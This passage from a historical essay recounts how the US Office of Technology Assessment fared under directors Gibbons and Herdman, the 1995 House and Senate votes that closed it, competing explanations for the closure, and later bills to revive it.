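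The Board's rules deserve some credit too. The trouble in 1984 came from a paper that the Board had not approved, which suggests that its approval was useful. But the parties had held equal numbers of seats since 1973, and the Board had controlled assessments from the start. The 1979 reforms mostly made the office faster and kept members better informed. Members' behavior changed more than the rules did. Johns recalled that they "dropped their jackets" when they entered the room and never tried to pressure each other across party lines. His account is probably a little generous, since he was describing his own former overseers.

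The political scientist Bruce Bimber attributes OTA's neutrality to the structure of Congress. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, he argues that the institutions experts work for shape their strategies. A president's adviser serves one person and can do well by supporting him. OTA had to satisfy both parties, two houses and dozens of committees, any of which might one day control its budget. Taking a side would have pleased some of them but alienated others whose support it needed, so neutrality was its safest way to survive.

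Bimber's theory explains why neutrality was worthwhile, but not why OTA became known for it only after 1979. Daddario and Peterson worked under the same act and the same kind of Board, and neither convinced Congress that the office was neutral. A director had to act on the incentive to be neutral. Gibbons arrived when the office had almost failed, which must have made that incentive much easier for him and the Board to see.

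Gibbons, the man most responsible for OTA's reputation for neutrality, left in January 1993 to become science adviser to President Clinton, a Democrat. Vice President Gore, who had been one of OTA's most loyal users in Congress, had recommended him, according to the American Institute of Physics. Senators of both parties praised him at his hearing, and the Senate confirmed him on 29 January.

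## What did Herdman inherit, and why did the office close under him?

Herdman inherited a respected office from Gibbons, but it was losing senior managers and its budget had almost stopped growing. He made it cheaper to run and kept up its output, and members of both parties fought for it in 1995. Congress closed it anyway, mainly because the new Republican leaders wanted to show that they would cut their own branch of government, and OTA was the easiest part to abolish.

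### Fewer managers, less money

Herdman, a physician, was the first director to come from OTA's staff. He had run the office's health and life sciences division under Gibbons after leaving the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center. He testified for OTA on health care reform in October 1991.

Several senior and administrative staff followed Gibbons to the White House science office during 1993, and an assistant director retired, according to Herdman's *Statement from OTA director*. Nobody seems to have used the moves to the White House against OTA in the debates of 1995, though a critic could have said that the managers of a neutral office had gone to work for a Democratic president.

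OTA had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees in fiscal 1995, according to *On the Edge* (1995), in AIP's science policy newsletter FYI. Congress later took back $0.7 million. After inflation, the remaining $21.3 million was about 5 percent less than the office received in fiscal 1992, according to Congressional Research Service figures. The cap on permanent staff was still 143, so the 190 must have included temporary employees.

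Herdman saved money mostly by cutting management. He merged three divisions into two and nine research programmes into six, and removed 35 to 40 percent of the senior management posts. This saved about $1.3 million a year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's annual report for fiscal 1994. He relied on reassignment and departures instead of layoffs, and by his account staff at every level helped plan the changes. Seven of the nine remaining senior managers were new to their jobs. He also appointed a managing editor to make the reports more consistent, apparently in response to the internal review that Gibbons had ordered.

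OTA still produced 50 reports in fiscal 1993 and 51 publications in 1994. But about a year after Gibbons left, Reppert reported in *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* that observers worried the reorganisation and the tight budget would make the office less effective. By then little was left of Daddario's early-warning system. Herdman told Reppert that the office was "not a blue-sky think tank" and could not afford to look 10 or 20 years ahead.

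In 1994 the appropriations committees, still under Democratic control, warned Herdman that OTA should concentrate more on science and technology and stay out of fields where it might duplicate other agencies' work. On 23 June the Board approved his plan for doing so, and OTA invited the committees' staff to Board meetings to see how it chose its studies. Less than five months later the Democrats lost both houses of Congress.

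### From the caucus vote to the last day

In December 1994 Senate Republicans voted to recommend abolishing OTA. Connie Mack of Florida had written the proposal with Pete Domenici of New Mexico, and then became chairman of the appropriations subcommittee that funded the office. The leaders of both houses treated the matter as a spending question, so it bypassed the committees that normally oversaw OTA.

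The House never formally appointed its members of the Board for the new Congress, so Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led the defence of the office as "Chair-designee". He and the other members testified, held press conferences and lobbied their colleagues. The National Academy of Sciences and many other scientific bodies wrote in support.

Herdman had less freedom to campaign, because he worked for the people deciding whether to close his office. At Mack's hearing on 26 May 1995, he argued that OTA's reports differed substantially from those of CRS and the General Accounting Office, and said he would accept a budget cut and find further savings. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley, both Republicans, spoke for OTA. *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (AIP's FYI, 1995) reports that Mack praised the office's work but objected that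 others did some of the same research and that some of its subjects were not strictly technological. Mack said afterwards that he had heard the arguments before.

On 8 June the House appropriations subcommittee, under Ron Packard of California, voted to eliminate OTA. Houghton and Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to keep its work going within the Library of Congress. The rules for the debate required them to find the money elsewhere in the bill, so they took it from the Library's budget and promised to restore it later. The Librarian of Congress then urged members to vote against the amendment.

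The House voted three times within about twelve hours in late June, as the Office of Technology Assessment described in its final annual report:

1. The amendment passed by a wide margin. Packard was the only member who had spoken against it.
2. Republican leaders insisted on a further vote, normally a formality, and their whips told members to oppose the amendment. It was losing by one vote when the presiding officer closed the voting, while two supporters were running down the aisle. The House broke into uproar and the leaders called a recess.
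3. The next day the leaders allowed a fresh vote, and the amendment passed.

OTA called the last margin "substantial", but Sternberg wrote in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides* that the House had approved the plan "narrowly". Herdman was surprised that it passed at all. As the House vote approached, he had gone to see Senator Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, to seek help in the Senate.

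Accounts of the money also differ. OTA called the House's plan a 25 percent cut, but *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, puts the funding at $15 million, about a third less than OTA's budget. It also reports that the work would have gone to the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, so the House had voted to continue OTA's work within another agency.

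In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, and Ted Stevens, a Republican, tried to pay for OTA with a 1 percent cut to the other agencies that served Congress. The Library of Congress objected, and the appropriations committee rejected the idea. Hollings tried again on the Senate floor on 20 July, and the Senate set his amendment aside by 54 votes to 45. Senators did not divide strictly along party lines. The Republicans Hatch, Stevens and Grassley spoke for OTA, while Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, called it "a luxury".

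Negotiators from the two houses settled the matter on 27 July. Packard offered to accept the Senate's decision. Fazio proposed funding OTA without taking money from the Library, but his amendment failed on a tied vote.

Congress provided $3.6 million for the closure, enough to pay 60 days' severance and keep 17 people for a few months. The rest of the staff worked until OTA closed on 29 September 1995 and produced a record 61 reports that fiscal year, 16 of which OTA distributed after the closure. The Board met once more, on 13 October.

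Herdman did not attack Congress in public. In his closing *Remarks* (1995) he called OTA "a unique experiment of the United States Congress", and in the final annual report he said it ended because Congress gave priority to balancing the budget. He was blunter in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, where he told Sternberg that the decision was "unfortunate" and that he did not think Congress could get what OTA had given it from anyone else. Kennedy told the Board that they had won "on the merits" but "lost narrowly on the politics".

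### Which explanations hold up?

Herdman's explanation that OTA closed because of the budget is only partly convincing. Congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. Closing OTA would save about a ninth of that, while the proposed 25 percent cut to the General Accounting Office would save some $112 million, about five times OTA's whole budget. Herdman had offered to take a cut, and the House bill was already below the spending limit in the draft budget resolution, so Congress could have afforded a smaller OTA.

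A smaller OTA would have been much less useful as a symbol. Republican leaders were asking the rest of the government to accept deep cuts, and abolishing one of Congress's own agencies was a simple way to show they were serious. OTA's final annual report gives this as their main argument. OTA's staff were not neutral, but the explanation fits the leaders' conduct well, especially their effort to reverse a vote they had lost. It also explains why praise for OTA's reports did little good, since Mack was not disputing their quality.

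Robert Walker of Pennsylvania, the new chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that the reports took too long. He had a point, since a chairman who requested a full assessment at the start of a two-year Congress might have little time left to use it. But the office already published more background papers than assessments (27 to 22 in fiscal 1994), and Walker said nothing about OTA in the committee and floor debates. Slowness probably lost OTA some support among the new chairmen, but it was not one of Mack's two objections.

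Senator Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the same subcommittee as Mack, had complained about duplication in 1979, and the appropriators did so again in 1994. OTA shared lists of current work with the other agencies every two weeks to avoid overlap, according to its own *The OTA Legacy*. Even so, in 1994 it published papers on estimates of national health spending and on how health reform would affect the federal budget. These subjects were close to the Congressional Budget Office's work and far from technology, but the Board had requested both papers, so Herdman could not easily have refused.

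It is unclear whether any Republican distrust remained from the Kennedy years. Kennedy chaired the Board again in 1993 and 1994, when he also chaired the Senate's labour and human resources committee. In fiscal 1994 that committee requested, alone or with others, at least ten of the 30 publications from OTA's health, education and environment division, which might have reminded some people of 1977. But the committee was responsible for health policy while Congress was debating health reform, and Mack did not mention Kennedy's influence among his reasons.

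The quarrel over missile defence seems to have mattered even less. Hatch, who had wanted an ethics inquiry after the Carter paper, now told the Senate that nearly everybody had confidence in OTA's work. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who supported missile defence, said OTA's studies had helped to justify adding $800 million for it. Most Republicans who had dealt closely with the office defended it, so Gibbons's reputation for neutrality had lasted, though distrust may well have persisted among Republicans who did not speak.

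Kunkle, writing before the final votes, argued that this reputation was part of the problem. CRS's forerunner had once seemed a doubtful home for technology assessment because it had no experience of public controversy. But OTA won trust largely by avoiding controversy, which weakened the case for a separate office. Its supporters would alarm Republicans if they claimed a bolder role for it, but if they called it a source of timely information, Republicans could answer that CRS already was one. Walker's demand for shorter studies would have removed the main remaining difference between OTA and CRS.

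The events of 1995 support much of this. Senate Republicans had said from the start that CRS could take over many of OTA's duties, and OTA's supporters in the House eventually proposed moving it into the Library. But Kunkle makes OTA and CRS sound more alike than they were. George Brown, still on the Board, pointed out that no other congressional agency had panels of opposing interests or a governing board drawn equally from both parties. A majority of the House evidently thought OTA's work was worth keeping. Kunkle explains why OTA was hard to defend, but not why the leaders wanted to close it.

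The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. This is plausible, since ordinary members could not request a study and most had no direct dealings with the staff. In early 1995 a *Congressional Quarterly* article called the office "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it. But some of the House members who voted for OTA must have seldom used it. They were willing to support it, but perhaps not to make its survival a condition of passing the bill.

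### What could a different director have changed?

No director could have prevented the Republican victory or kept Mack from becoming chairman of the subcommittee. The senators' December vote came before the new committee chairmen took office, so Herdman had no time to win them over with useful work. He had already cut management, published short papers and accepted a smaller budget, which was much of what a critic might have asked for.

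Still, the votes were close. Five more senators could have saved Hollings's amendment, and one more vote would have carried Fazio's in the conference. A director with closer ties to Republican leaders might have won those votes. Gibbons had built such ties over more than 13 years, while Herdman had been in charge for less than two when the campaign began. Herdman or Gibbons could also have done more, well before 1994, to give ordinary members quick answers and a reason to value the office. The most likely result would have been a smaller office inside the Library of Congress, since that was all the House had agreed to save.

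### After the closure

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could bring OTA back by funding it and appointing a new Board. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final law left the money out. The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, took on some of OTA's work in 2002. It had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019, when it created a separate science and technology team. On 29 October 2026 five representatives, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among their reasons. Both parties would help govern the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement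 Act*. Its managers would have to coordinate with the Government Accountability Office and CRS to avoid duplication, and answer questions within two weeks, according to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026). The bill specified no funding.
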